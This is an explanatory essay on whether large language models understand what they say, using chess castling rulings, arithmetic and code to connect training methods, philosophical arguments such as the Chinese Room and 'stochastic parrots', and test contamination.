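# Whether large language models understand, and when their rulings can be trusted

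## How a language model produces a ruling, and what "understanding" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers build a model by running an enormous collection of writing through a network of simple calculating units and adjusting the network's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until it continues text well. People use chatbots to draft letters and summarise reports, and also as referees, asking whether a chess move is legal, whether a mathematical proof holds or what a piece of code will do. These questions each have one correct answer. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a chatbot that answers them correctly understands the subject or only strings together words that tend to go together. They also disagree about whether the difference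 matters to someone who just needs the right answer.

### Rulings, and a question about castling

A ruling is an answer that applies fixed rules to a particular case and is either correct or incorrect. Saying whether a chess move is legal is a ruling, and so is saying what the programming language Python returns for "a" + "ab" ("aab"). Saying which chess opening suits a beginner is not a ruling, because no fixed rules determine the answer.

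Official rulebooks contain both kinds of question. The international chess federation's Laws of Chess (FIDE, 2022) define a legal move as one that meets all the relevant requirements of Articles 3.1 to 3.9, which leaves the arbiter no discretion. But when an irregularity forces the players back to an earlier position, the arbiter uses "best judgement" to reset the clocks, and two competent arbiters could choose different times.

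Rulings are much easier to test than answers on matters of taste, because an examiner can mark them against the rule itself. The examiner can count the errors, compare two systems on the same thousand cases, and often leave the marking to another program. Answers on matters of taste can only be judged by what people prefer, so the results also depend on who grades them. If a chatbot answers yes to a question about a rule and later answers no to the same question, at least one answer is wrong, and an observer can tell this without knowing the rule. However, a system that guesses on yes-or-no questions will be right about half the time, so one correct ruling is poor evidence that the next will be correct.

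Castling makes a good example because the rule is short and people still get it wrong. It is the only chess move in which a player moves two pieces at once. The king goes two squares towards one of its rooks, and that rook lands on the square the king crossed. If a black bishop attacks White's rook in the corner, may White castle with that rook?

Under the FIDE Laws, White may castle with a rook that is under attack, if the other conditions hold. White must not have moved the king or that rook earlier in the game, and no piece may stand between the two. Black must also not be attacking the square where the king starts, the one it crosses or the one where it lands. On the kingside these are e1, f1 and g1 (players letter the files a to h and number the ranks 1 to 8). The rook starts on h1, so an attack on that square doesn't prevent castling. On the queenside the king's squares are e1, d1 and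 c1, so White may castle while Black attacks the rook on a1 or the square it crosses, b1.

Most players learn a shorter version, that you cannot castle out of, through or into check. This is accurate because only a king can be in check. But if someone carelessly retells it as "you cannot castle out of or through an attack", the rule seems to cover the rook as well, and the natural answer to the question is no.

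Even strong chess players have been unsure of the castling rules. The chess historian Edward Winter documents several cases in *Castling in Chess*. In 1974, when Viktor Korchnoi was playing Anatoly Karpov for the right to challenge the world champion, he was unsure whether he could castle with his rook under attack. He later wrote that the situation had never come up in some 2,500 games, but one of Winter's correspondents found a 1956 game in Poltava in which Korchnoi had castled legally with his rook under attack. In Adelaide in 1960, the Soviet grandmaster Yuri Averbakh questioned an opponent's queenside castling because the rook had crossed a square under attack. People, at least, can follow a rule without being able to state it.

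### What the first stage of training produces

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Software first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and converts to 359, 71 and 66291. The pieces need not mean anything, because the vocabulary is based on how often units occur together. Byte-pair encoding, the standard method according to teaching slides from the University of Washington, starts with the smallest units and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbours. Common words tend to end up whole and rare ones in fragments. Tokenizers use single characters only as a last resort, as the lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705* explain, so it is not quite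 right to describe a chatbot as "predicting characters".

Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows the calculation for the words "So long and thanks for", with a toy vocabulary of four words. The network produces a score for each: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A real model does the same over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

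The probability of a longer text follows by multiplication. For a text of n tokens, w₁ to wₙ,

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". If a model puts 0.8 on "Charles" after the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and 0.95 on "Darwin" after "Charles", the whole answer has a probability of 0.76.

Next-token prediction is the task of getting these probabilities right, and pretraining, the first stage of training, consists only of this task. At each position in a training text, the model assigns its probabilities and the training program compares them with the token that came next. The penalty, or loss, is −log P(true next token). If "all" is the true next word and the model gave it a probability of 0.44, the loss is 0.82, using natural logarithms; with a probability of 0.08, it would be 2.53. The program averages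 the loss over many positions and adjusts the network's numbers slightly to lower it. Since the logarithm turns the product above into a sum, lowering the average loss is the same as raising the probability of the whole training text.

To generate text, a program picks a token, appends it and runs the calculation again. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding. Jurafsky and Martin note that this produces generic and repetitive prose, so chatbots generally draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. A setting called temperature divides the scores before the softmax step. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Random drawing is one reason the same question can receive different rulings.

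Suppose a model fresh from pretraining is asked the castling question, and 60 per cent of the answers to it in the training text begin with "No", which is wrong, and 40 per cent with "Yes". If the model gives "No" a probability p and "Yes" the rest, its average loss on these answers is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.6. A perfect predictor would therefore reproduce the split. Greedy decoding would then give the wrong ruling every time, and random drawing would give it six times in ten. Lowering the temperature to 0.5, as people often do for factual questions, squares both probabilities and rescales them, so the wrong answer comes up 69 per cent of the time. The 0.6 measures how common an answer is in the text. Calibration is a separate property, which measures whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

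The percentages are invented, and plenty of writing states the castling rule correctly. A model's output also depends on the whole prompt, so if a question cites the FIDE article, the continuation may more closely resemble the writing of people who have read it. And accurate prediction sometimes requires the right answer. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model can learn arithmetic from sentences such as "The square root of 4 is 2". Records of real games also contradict the careless version of the rule, because players sometimes castle with a rook under attack. But the loss contains no term for truth, so a false sentence counts as much as a true one that occurs equally often.

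### What later training, written steps and tools change

Chatbots go through further training, called post-training, which begins with more imitation. In instruction tuning, developers use the same loss to train the model on instructions paired with correct responses, so that it answers a question when it might otherwise have continued with more questions. Developers then change the objective. They collect pairs of answers, usually have people mark one as accepted and the other as rejected, and train the model to produce the accepted kind. This training can reward an answer even if it is uncommon on the web. Human ratings also introduce their own errors, since a rater who learned the careless version of the castling rule will reject the correct answer.

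Developers can train a model to make rulings without relying on raters, because a program can check whether a move is legal or a sum is correct, and training can reward correct answers directly. This is one way to produce a reasoning model, a model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Keller and Eisenmann report that such steps improve performance on various tasks that involve logic and relations.

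Part of the explanation is that every token the model writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one. If the model answers the castling question at once, the probability of "Yes" depends only on the question. Suppose it first writes that the king starts on e1, crosses f1 and lands on g1, that Black attacks none of these squares, and that the restriction covers only the king. "Yes" is then far more probable, even for a model that would have made the common mistake if it had answered at once. But if an early step wrongly states that the rook must not be under attack, the later steps will tend to lead to "No".

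The claim that a language model "only predicts likely text", which is the thought behind the phrase "stochastic parrot", therefore describes pretraining better than it describes the finished model. The finished model still computes a probability for each possible next token, but "likely" now means something different. After pretraining, a likely answer is one that resembles the way writing on the web continues, while after post-training it is one that resembles what earned rewards, which for a reasoning model can mean correct answers. Whatever a chatbot writes was likely according to the chatbot, whether it is right or wrong, so calling an answer likely in this sense doesn't explain why it is right or wrong.

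Keller and Eisenmann call it a misconception that a simple objective implies simple processing. They draw a comparison with evolution, where the simple requirements of survival and reproduction gave rise to territorial behaviour and social bonds. The comparison shows that complex machinery can develop under a simple objective, but whether it has developed in a particular model, for a particular subject, needs to be tested by experiment.

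Many chatbots also have tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system as a model and a harness, which is ordinary code that builds the prompts, calls outside programs and processes the answers. A chatbot with tools can look up the Laws of Chess, or write and run a short program that lists the legal moves. If it runs such a program, the program determines the ruling, and the model only has to set up the position correctly and report the result. The trustworthiness of a chatbot's rulings should therefore be judged separately with and without a chess program.

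### Four senses of "understanding"

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, recommend that anyone who uses the verb "understand" specify both the system and what it is supposed to understand. One might ask, for example, whether this version of this model, without tools, understands castling, since a system may understand one part of a game and not another. They also show how people can agree on every fact and still disagree about understanding. Suppose two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of measurements. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t the time, and ignores air resistance. On a certain test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent right and EQUATION 76 per cent. Someone who equates understanding with performance will favour LOOK-UP, while someone who treats performance as a clue to what goes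 on inside will favour EQUATION.

Chen and colleagues sort accounts of understanding by what each requires, without choosing one as correct. For rulings, four senses are worth distinguishing: reliable ability across new cases, an internal model of the subject, grounding, and conscious comprehension.

Reliable ability means giving correct rulings on cases the system has not met before. The evidence is graded performance, and a great deal depends on which cases the examiner picks. LOOK-UP fails as soon as someone asks about a time that is missing from its table. With castling, a system that follows the careless rule will agree with the Laws in many positions:

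| Square under attack | Ruling under the FIDE Laws | Ruling under the careless version |
|---|---|---|
| None | Legal | Legal |
| f1, castling kingside (the king crosses it) | Illegal | Illegal |
| h1, castling kingside (the rook starts there) | Legal | Illegal |
| b1, castling queenside (only the rook crosses it) | Legal | Illegal |

If nine in ten test positions are like those in the top two rows, the careless rule scores 90 per cent. The stock question about the attacked rook is not much help either, because the question and its answer may both be in the training data, a problem known as contamination. Better tests use fresh positions and vary both relevant and irrelevant details. Even then, as Chen and colleagues point out, inferring a general ability from observed performance means going beyond the cases anyone has tried.

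An internal model could help to justify that step. An internal model is a structure inside the network that tracks the state of something, such as which squares Black attacks, and that the network uses to produce its output. The use matters because a system can encode information and still fail to apply it. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it, and few people would say that person understands the law. To provide evidence for an internal model of the castling position, researchers would therefore have to find the information in the network's activity and then show that altering it changes the ruling.

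In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) combines several of these requirements. He holds that a system understands a property of its target if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has stable links to the target and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn thinks that current systems often meet this standard, but that their understanding is "fractured" and unifies little. For castling, that might mean a patchwork of partial rules, each good for one type of position, instead of the single condition in the Laws. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) also look for understanding inside the network and distinguish three levels of it. The most basic level, conceptual understanding, arises when the network forms "features", which are directions in the space of its internal activity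 that correspond to concepts. They add that such findings must be combined with a theory of what understanding is before they count against the view that models merely imitate.

Grounding is a connection between words and the things they are about, as distinct from the connections among words. Evidence about a system's grounding includes what its training data recorded, whether it has processed images, and whether it can act and receive feedback. Some philosophers hold that a model's word "strawberry" refers to strawberries because the people who wrote the training text had experience with the fruit. Critics think reference requires more, such as sensory contact or an intention to communicate.

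A system needs less connection to the world to understand chess than to understand strawberries, since the rules of chess are themselves a text and notation fully captures the abstract arrangement on the board. It still needs a link to the rules now in force and to the position actually on the board. Alexander Beliavsky had trouble with the first link at Tilburg in 1986, when, as Winter records, he asked the arbiter whether he could castle and explained that FIDE changed its rules so often. The second link fails when a chatbot misreads a photograph of the board and then reasons faultlessly about the wrong position.

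Conscious comprehension is the experience of grasping something. There is no widely accepted way to measure it, in machines or otherwise, so it is hard to say what evidence would show whether a language model has it. We can still assess a model's reliability, because two systems that give the same ruling in every position have the same error rate, even if only one of them has experiences. Chen and colleagues note that people's feeling of understanding is also a poor guide to whether they understand. They allow that experience may matter more when the thing to be understood is another person's grief, or when the machine is meant to be a companion. If experience did help a system apply the castling rule, its rulings would be more accurate, and an examiner could measure the improvement.

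## Arguments from principle: can a system trained to predict text understand it?

Some philosophers and linguists hold that the way developers build and train a language model settles whether it understands, so nobody needs to test it. Several of them conclude that it cannot understand. Others start from the same training method and conclude that a good enough predictor must understand its subject, or that its words at least have meaning.

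### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known sceptical argument in 1980, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. A rulebook in English tells him which characters to pass back, and it identifies the characters only by their shapes. The rulebook is so good that the people outside take his answers for those of a native speaker, yet Searle doesn't understand a word. He draws a general conclusion:

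1. A program only manipulates symbols according to their shape.
2. A person could carry out the same program by hand, and give the same answers, without understanding the symbols.
3. Therefore running a program is not enough for understanding, whatever the program is.

The best reply, known as the systems reply, is that the person in the room is one part of a larger system that includes the rulebook and the notes, and the whole system may understand Chinese even though the person does not. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and walk out of the room. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply deny that this follows, because people have no access to most of what goes on in their own brains. Searle needs the further premise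 that if the person carrying out the program doesn't understand, nothing else in the set-up does.

This premise rests on intuition, and intuition is a poor guide at the scale of a language model. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token. A person doing one per second would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single token, such as the word "the". It is hard to say with confidence whether such a process could amount to understanding. The systems reply leaves the matter open, since it gives no positive reason to think the room understands.

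The example is most persuasive about conscious comprehension, because we imagine looking at the characters and understanding nothing. It is not evidence against reliable ability, since Searle stipulates that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. If someone passed in the question about castling with an attacked rook, the room would answer correctly as often as a Chinese speaker would.

### Dictionaries and an octopus

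In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that nobody can learn what words mean from a dictionary alone, because each definition leads only to more words. If words get their meaning from a connection to things, and a model trained on text has only the connections among words, then the model never learns what the words mean.

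Harnad thought that only some words need their own connection to the world. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description. A system might therefore need direct contact with only a limited number of things and could learn the rest from text. Many current models have some contact of this kind. Van Duijn and colleagues use the term "large language model" for systems that also process images, computer code and tool commands. Sceptics doubt that such additions help much. Salvaggio (2026), a writer and artist sympathetic to the sceptical side, gives the example of a chatbot that checks live data to see whether a train has left the station. The data makes the chatbot more useful, but Salvaggio thinks it changes little at the level of meaning, because the train's status arrives as more text.

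In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange messages over an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict one islander's replies. One day it cuts the cable and replies in that islander's place. It manages small talk well, and when the other islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, it gets by with vague praise. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

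Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent that a speaker uses it to convey. That intent is usually about something outside language. They argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because the text contains the expressions without the intents and nobody can learn a relation from one side alone. In lecture slides on the paper, Bender draws a comparison with babies learning to speak, for whom hearing a language on television or radio is not enough and interaction is the key.

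The story relies on a definition of meaning, but it also predicts that the octopus, which learns only from text, could not explain how to fend off a bear with sticks. Today's chatbots readily do so, because people have written a great deal about bears, sticks and weapons. The octopus overheard only two people, so it may have failed because it had so little text to learn from. Bender and Koller can still insist that even good advice would mean nothing to the octopus, but then their argument depends entirely on their definition of meaning, and the failure with the bear no longer supports it. *You Are Not a Parrot*, a commentary on Elizabeth Weil's identically titled 2023 magazine profile of Bender, likens the story to the Chinese Room and objects that both arguments assume what they set out to prove.

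### What "stochastic parrot" means

The phrase "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means random) comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper is mostly about the risks of building ever larger language models, including their environmental impact and training data too large for anyone to document. It describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data, according to probabilistic information about how they combine and "without any reference to meaning".

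"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model's text has no basis in an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. The systems may well lack an intention to communicate, but a ruling doesn't require one, and a pocket calculator gives correct sums without one. Salvaggio finds the claim about readers the hardest to accept, since a whole industry adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader. The claim about a model of the world matters most for rulings, and researchers can investigate it. In small networks, they have found structures that track an Othello board or the state of a running program.

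The image of stitching fits older n-gram models better than neural networks. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) describes n-gram models, which estimate the next word by counting how often it followed the previous few words, perhaps three, in a body of text. These counts give no useful estimate for a run of words that never appeared in that text. A neural network represents each word as a long list of numbers and gives related words similar lists, so what it learns about one word carries over to related ones. It can therefore assign sensible probabilities to sentences that appear nowhere in its training data.

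A common retort is that people are stochastic parrots too. According to the commentary on Weil's profile, if human thinking takes place in a network of neurons, it also consists of reactions based on the probability that a situation resembles earlier ones. Bender rejects the comparison in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*. She agrees that people reuse phrases they have heard, but says they do so because the phrases mean something to them and they want to communicate. This is a fair point about how a person differs from a chatbot, but it doesn't settle whether a person who means to communicate and repeats the careless version of the castling rule is a better guide to the rule than a chatbot.

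Bender also applied the idea to trust in a 2024 lecture at Harvey Mudd College. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to asking a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers. Taken literally, this claim can be tested. Someone who guessed at random on 100 yes-or-no questions would get 90 or more right less than once in 10¹⁶ attempts, so a system that does this regularly isn't guessing. The remark is more defensible if "by chance" means that truth plays no part in producing the answer. That is roughly accurate for a model that has only been pretrained, but not for one that developers have then rewarded for correct answers.

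Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell each returned to the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2026, in "Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions" and "No, 'AI' is not a Stochastic Parrot" respectively. The 2021 definition covers only language models, so it leaves out other things people call AI, such as a chess engine that searches for strong moves. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "AI" has never named a coherent set of technologies. She writes that programs that predict protein shapes, play chess or translate are separate systems, each built for its purpose, and that grouping them under one name creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly. This is right about protein predictors and chess engines but less convincing about chatbots, since a single language model can now translate, write programs and attempt a game of chess.

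In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), Bender and Nanna Inie object to human-sounding descriptions of these systems in general, and hold that the systems do not really answer questions or make "mistakes". One can accept their advice about vocabulary and still mark rulings as correct or incorrect. If a chatbot outputs "No, you may not castle" when the Laws of Chess permit the move, the output is incorrect, whatever we call the process that produced it.

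### Why prediction might be enough

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known argument on the other side in a 2023 public conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. His example was a long detective novel, with many characters and clues, in which the detective names the criminal on the last page. To predict that name, Sutskever argued, a reader has to have followed the plot. More generally, text is the product of events, people and reasoning, so the better a system predicts text, the more it must have captured of whatever produced it.

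The best reply is that a system can often predict well without working out the answer. An experienced reader of detective novels may pick the least likely suspect and ignore the clues. The training method also gives little reward for solving the mystery. If the novel has 100,000 tokens and solving it raises the probability of the criminal's name from 0.1 to 0.9, the loss on that token falls by 2.2, but the average loss over the book falls by only about 0.00002. A model could improve far more by getting better at dialogue and punctuation. Sutskever's defenders can answer that training covers trillions of words, and that once a model has exhausted the easy improvements, only the hard ones remain. Even so, the argument shows that training favours a model of the underlying events where such a model improves prediction, but doesn't guarantee that one will form.

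Chess records support Sutskever's argument better than detective novels do. Records of real games contain almost no illegal moves, so a model that places a tenth of its probability on illegal moves could lower its loss by about 0.1 on every move by shifting that probability to legal ones. Training on game records therefore pushes a model strongly and constantly towards tracking the board. The push is much weaker for rare cases, such as castling with the rook under attack. A model might learn castling well from game records and still, like Korchnoi, be unsure whether it is legal in that case.

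Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that a language model's words can have meaning without any contact with the world. Their argument, as Millière and Buckner present it, relies on conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept's meaning is the part it plays in a network of related concepts and inferences. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, for example, although neither has a clear counterpart in the world. People rely on these roles when they write, so text is full of evidence about them, and a model trained on text can learn them. If the theory is right, a model that learns these roles learns meaning.

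The philosopher Ned Block, who developed a version of this theory in 1986, required the roles to connect what a thinker senses with what it does, and a language model neither senses nor acts in any straightforward way. Holism is another problem, because if every meaning depends on the whole network, changing one part threatens to change them all. Millière and Buckner think the most serious difficulty is that it is unclear whether the statistical patterns a model picks up are inferential roles or only imitate them. For example, the words "castle", "rook" and "attack" occur together in both correct and careless statements of the castling rule, so a model could learn the association from either. The role of the correct rule includes the inference from "Black attacks only h1" to "White may still castle", and an examiner can check whether a model draws it.

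Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) ask the narrower question of whether a language model's words refer to anything. They build on Saul Kripke's theory that a name refers to a person because a chain of use leads back to when someone first gave that person the name. A speaker can join the chain while knowing almost nothing about the person. Someone who wrongly thinks that Einstein invented the atomic bomb is still talking about Einstein. Language models take their words from people who belong to such chains. If we can count the models as members of the speech community, their words refer too.

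The main objection is that Kripke required a speaker to intend to use the name for the same person as those who passed it on, and it is not clear that a language model intends anything. Steffen Koch argues that the models' design takes the place of this intention, since developers build them to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement, pointing to cases where people refer to something involuntarily. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models to other cultural technologies, whose output has meaning because it derives from what people wrote. That view does not easily explain the names a chatbot invents for the parts of a picture it has drawn with keyboard characters, because nobody has used those names before. For such cases, Lederman and Mahowald suggest that we may attribute intentions to a model if doing so gives the most workable explanation of its behaviour.

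A chatbot's words can refer to things without its rulings being correct. By Kripke's own reasoning, speakers can refer to something even if most of their beliefs about it are false. If a chatbot's word "castling" refers to castling, its answer is about castling and can be right or wrong, but the argument gives no reason to expect it to be right.

### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981, Block constructed a counterexample to the idea that we can judge a system's intelligence by what it does, a natural approach if arguments from training and design are inconclusive. He imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by searching a gigantic database of all possible exchanges and printing the matching reply. It behaves exactly like an intelligent speaker but only looks up answers that its programmers stored in advance. Most people who consider the case agree that the machine is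 not intelligent. If they are right, intelligent behaviour alone does not prove intelligence.

The database could not exist in practice. Schüle points out that a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten words, about the number of atoms in the Earth. Most of these sequences are gibberish, but a real conversation runs to far more than ten words. A language model with billions of adjustable numbers cannot hold anything like such a table. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models memorise some passages word for word, but can memorise only a limited amount and also produce text found nowhere in their training data. A language model is therefore not literally Block's machine.

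Sceptics also make a more careful argument, that a model might succeed on cases that closely resemble its training examples, by filling in between them, and fail on cases that are really different. Statisticians call handling the first kind of case interpolation and handling the second extrapolation. As evidence, the sceptics point to models that solve a problem and then fail when its wording changes slightly. A model's success can count against this view if the test cases are far enough from the training data, but it is often hard to know whether they are, since few outsiders know what the data contained.

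For a short rule, the difference between looking up an answer and understanding the rule becomes less clear. If it is White's turn and the king and kingside rook are both on the board, whether White may castle kingside depends on seven yes-or-no facts: whether the king has moved, whether the rook has moved, whether a piece stands on f1, whether one stands on g1, and whether Black attacks e1, f1 or g1. These facts have 128 possible combinations, and only one permits castling. A table with 128 rows would give a correct ruling every time, and it would contain the same information as the rule in the Laws of Chess. Working out the seven facts from the position on the board is the difficult part, and no table of manageable size could do that for every position. Block's example therefore gives little reason to distrust a system's castling rulings if it has passed a broad enough test, though it does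 show that we cannot tell from a perfect score how the system reached its answers.

### From "trained to predict" to "only predicts"

Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to infer that a system only predicts tokens, and therefore doesn't reason or understand, because developers trained it to predict the next token. Many sceptical remarks about chatbots rely on this inference. Millière and Buckner object that it leaves out post-training and treats the training objective as a complete description of what the system does. A model trained only to predict text may, for example, learn to translate or solve mathematical problems because these abilities help with prediction.

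An older dispute shows how this kind of inference can go wrong. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that a statistical model could not tell the grammatical nonsense "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from the same words in reverse order, since both would be equally remote from ordinary English. For decades many linguists believed that no system could learn grammar from the statistics of text. Modern language models handle a wide range of cases like "The keys to the cabinet", where the correct next word is "are" even though the nearest noun is singular. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers trained models only on text in which subject and verb were adjacent, and the models still made them agree when many words came between. These results concern grammar, not meaning, so Bender and Koller could accept them all. The results are still a reason for caution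 about using the form of a model's training data to infer what it cannot learn.

Schüle, however, thinks that post-training mainly controls a model's output and leaves its internal representation of language largely as it was, and cites earlier GPT models that showed similar abilities with meaning before developers added this step. The disagreement matters because what an internal state represents may depend on its function. Philosophers who study representation generally hold that a state represents something only if it can also misrepresent it. A state in a frog's brain may respond to flies and occasionally to bees. To say that it represents flies, and that a response to a bee is an error, we need a standard of error. The usual proposal is that this standard comes from whatever evolution or learning selected the state to do.

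If learning selected a model's internal states only for predicting text, it is hard to see how any of them could have the function of representing the world. Millière and Buckner grant the difficulty, but they report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that post-training on human preferences can supply that function. In the earlier castling example, a purely predictive model that favours the common wrong answer is doing what its training selected it to do, so it has made no error by that standard. If developers then train the model with a program that checks rulings against the Laws of Chess, the same answer also becomes an error by the standard of its training. Training on checked answers at least gives the model's states a function that involves being correct, though Schüle may be right that some forms of post-training change little inside a model.

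Some limits on language models do follow from their design. Millière and Buckner note that mathematicians can prove bounds on what a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current models, can compute under given conditions. It cannot solve certain problems unless developers change the network or the way it produces answers, for example by letting it write out intermediate steps. These proofs are more informative than the general inference from "trained to predict", because they establish which problems a model cannot solve and under what conditions.

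### Chess, arithmetic and code

Chess, arithmetic and programming seem to need less grounding than talk of strawberries, because formal rules largely fix their content. Bender and Koller anticipated this and used a programming language in one of their examples. They imagine a model that learns from all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a code-sharing website, but never sees what a program does when it runs. They consider it unreasonable to ask this model to run a new program and give the output, because the code alone doesn't contain the relation between a program and its result.

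Their point holds for at least some features of a language. In Java, dividing the whole number −7 by 2 gives −3, because Java drops the fraction. Python's whole-number division operator rounds down, giving −4. A line of code containing such a division is well-formed under either convention, so the line itself doesn't show which one applies, though a very attentive learner might find clues in how programmers use the result afterwards.

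Actual training data, however, also include manuals, textbooks and forum posts in which people quote a line of code together with its output. Bender and Koller acknowledged that code on GitHub contains unit tests, which are short checks of what a piece of code should return for a given input. They agreed that a learner could in principle learn the meaning of Java from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, and they counted this as partial grounding. Their conclusion therefore applies to an imaginary model that has seen no outputs, not to the models people use.

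The concession explains why the grounding objection is weaker for formal subjects. Bender and Koller's argument depends on the training text containing expressions but not what they are about. A program is about its output, which is also text. The same goes for a sum and its answer, or a chess position and its list of legal moves. Training data can therefore contain both, and developers can use a computer to generate as many more examples as they want. A rook is also defined entirely by its role in the game (a bottle cap can replace a lost one), so Piantadosi and Hill's theory fits chess unusually well.

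Another argument from principle matters more for these subjects. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic: anyone who can understand "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". Classical computer programs have this property because they apply rules to symbols according to their structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that neural networks either lack it or have it only because they implement a classical program. A formal rule applies to every case of the right form, however unusual, so if networks do lack this property, they may rule wrongly on some of those cases.

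Researchers have trained networks on artificial languages and tested them on combinations withheld from training, with mixed results. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers put familiar words into familiar structures almost perfectly, but that in a 2022 study they failed almost completely when they had to build new structures, such as phrases nested more deeply than any in training. Later work traced part of this failure to accidental features of the test materials, and the networks did much better once researchers removed them. Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a network on a long series of small invented languages, and it matched people's accuracy on new instructions. Critics found that it still failed on trivial variations, such as an instruction calling for more repetitions than any in training. People are not perfectly systematic either, so how serious these failures are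 depends partly on whether we compare a network with a person or with an ideal rule-follower, which is the stricter standard that a chess arbiter or a compiler has to meet.

### How researchers divide

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed language-processing researchers in 2022. They asked whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of 480 respondents, 51 per cent agreed and 49 per cent disagreed. When the question allowed for training on images and other data besides text, agreement rose to 67 per cent, which suggests that some of the doubts were about grounding. Only 36 per cent thought that text-only tests could measure how well a model understands language. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it records opinions about much weaker systems than today's.

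Bender debated the question in March 2025 with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who led a 2023 paper that claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in a language model. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender argued that understanding involves context and cues from the speaker as well as words, and that a chatbot makes sense only because its readers make sense of it. She called the opposite view an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence, including access to the data behind it. Bubeck said that understanding is "in the eye of the beholder" and a matter of degree. He cited the models' rapid progress in mathematics, but said that benchmarks don't show understanding and that the only way to judge it is to interact with a system and probe how deep it can go.

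## Experiments that change a familiar problem

In many experiments, researchers take a problem that models solve well, change it so that a memorised answer no longer fits but the same method still works, and compare the scores. A model should do well on both versions if it has learned the method, but only on the original if it has just learned which answer usually follows a familiar question. Researchers can run these experiments without an agreed definition of understanding or access to the training data.

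### Contamination and other reasons for a drop

The main reason for running such experiments is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains test questions or their answers. Developers train on a large part of the public web, where popular tests appear with their solutions. An exact copy of a question is the most obvious case, but a reworded copy or many questions built to the same pattern also help the model. Contamination matters more to an examiner than to someone who asks a leaked question. A memorised correct answer is still correct, but it makes the score a poor guide to how the model will do on questions it hasn't seen.

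Examiners can keep their questions secret, write new ones after a model's training has ended, or have a program generate more than anyone could have published. These precautions produce new examples of a familiar task. An altered-problem test changes the task itself. A model that correctly answers thousands of new sums in base 10 may still fail in base 9.

A model may score lower on the altered version for reasons other than having recited its answers to the original. The new version may need more steps or harder ones. Its wording may be unclear, so that the model solves the old problem instead. The full answer may be longer than the model can write. Scores on a small test also vary by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 80 per cent, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, so scores of 75 and 84 would both be unremarkable.

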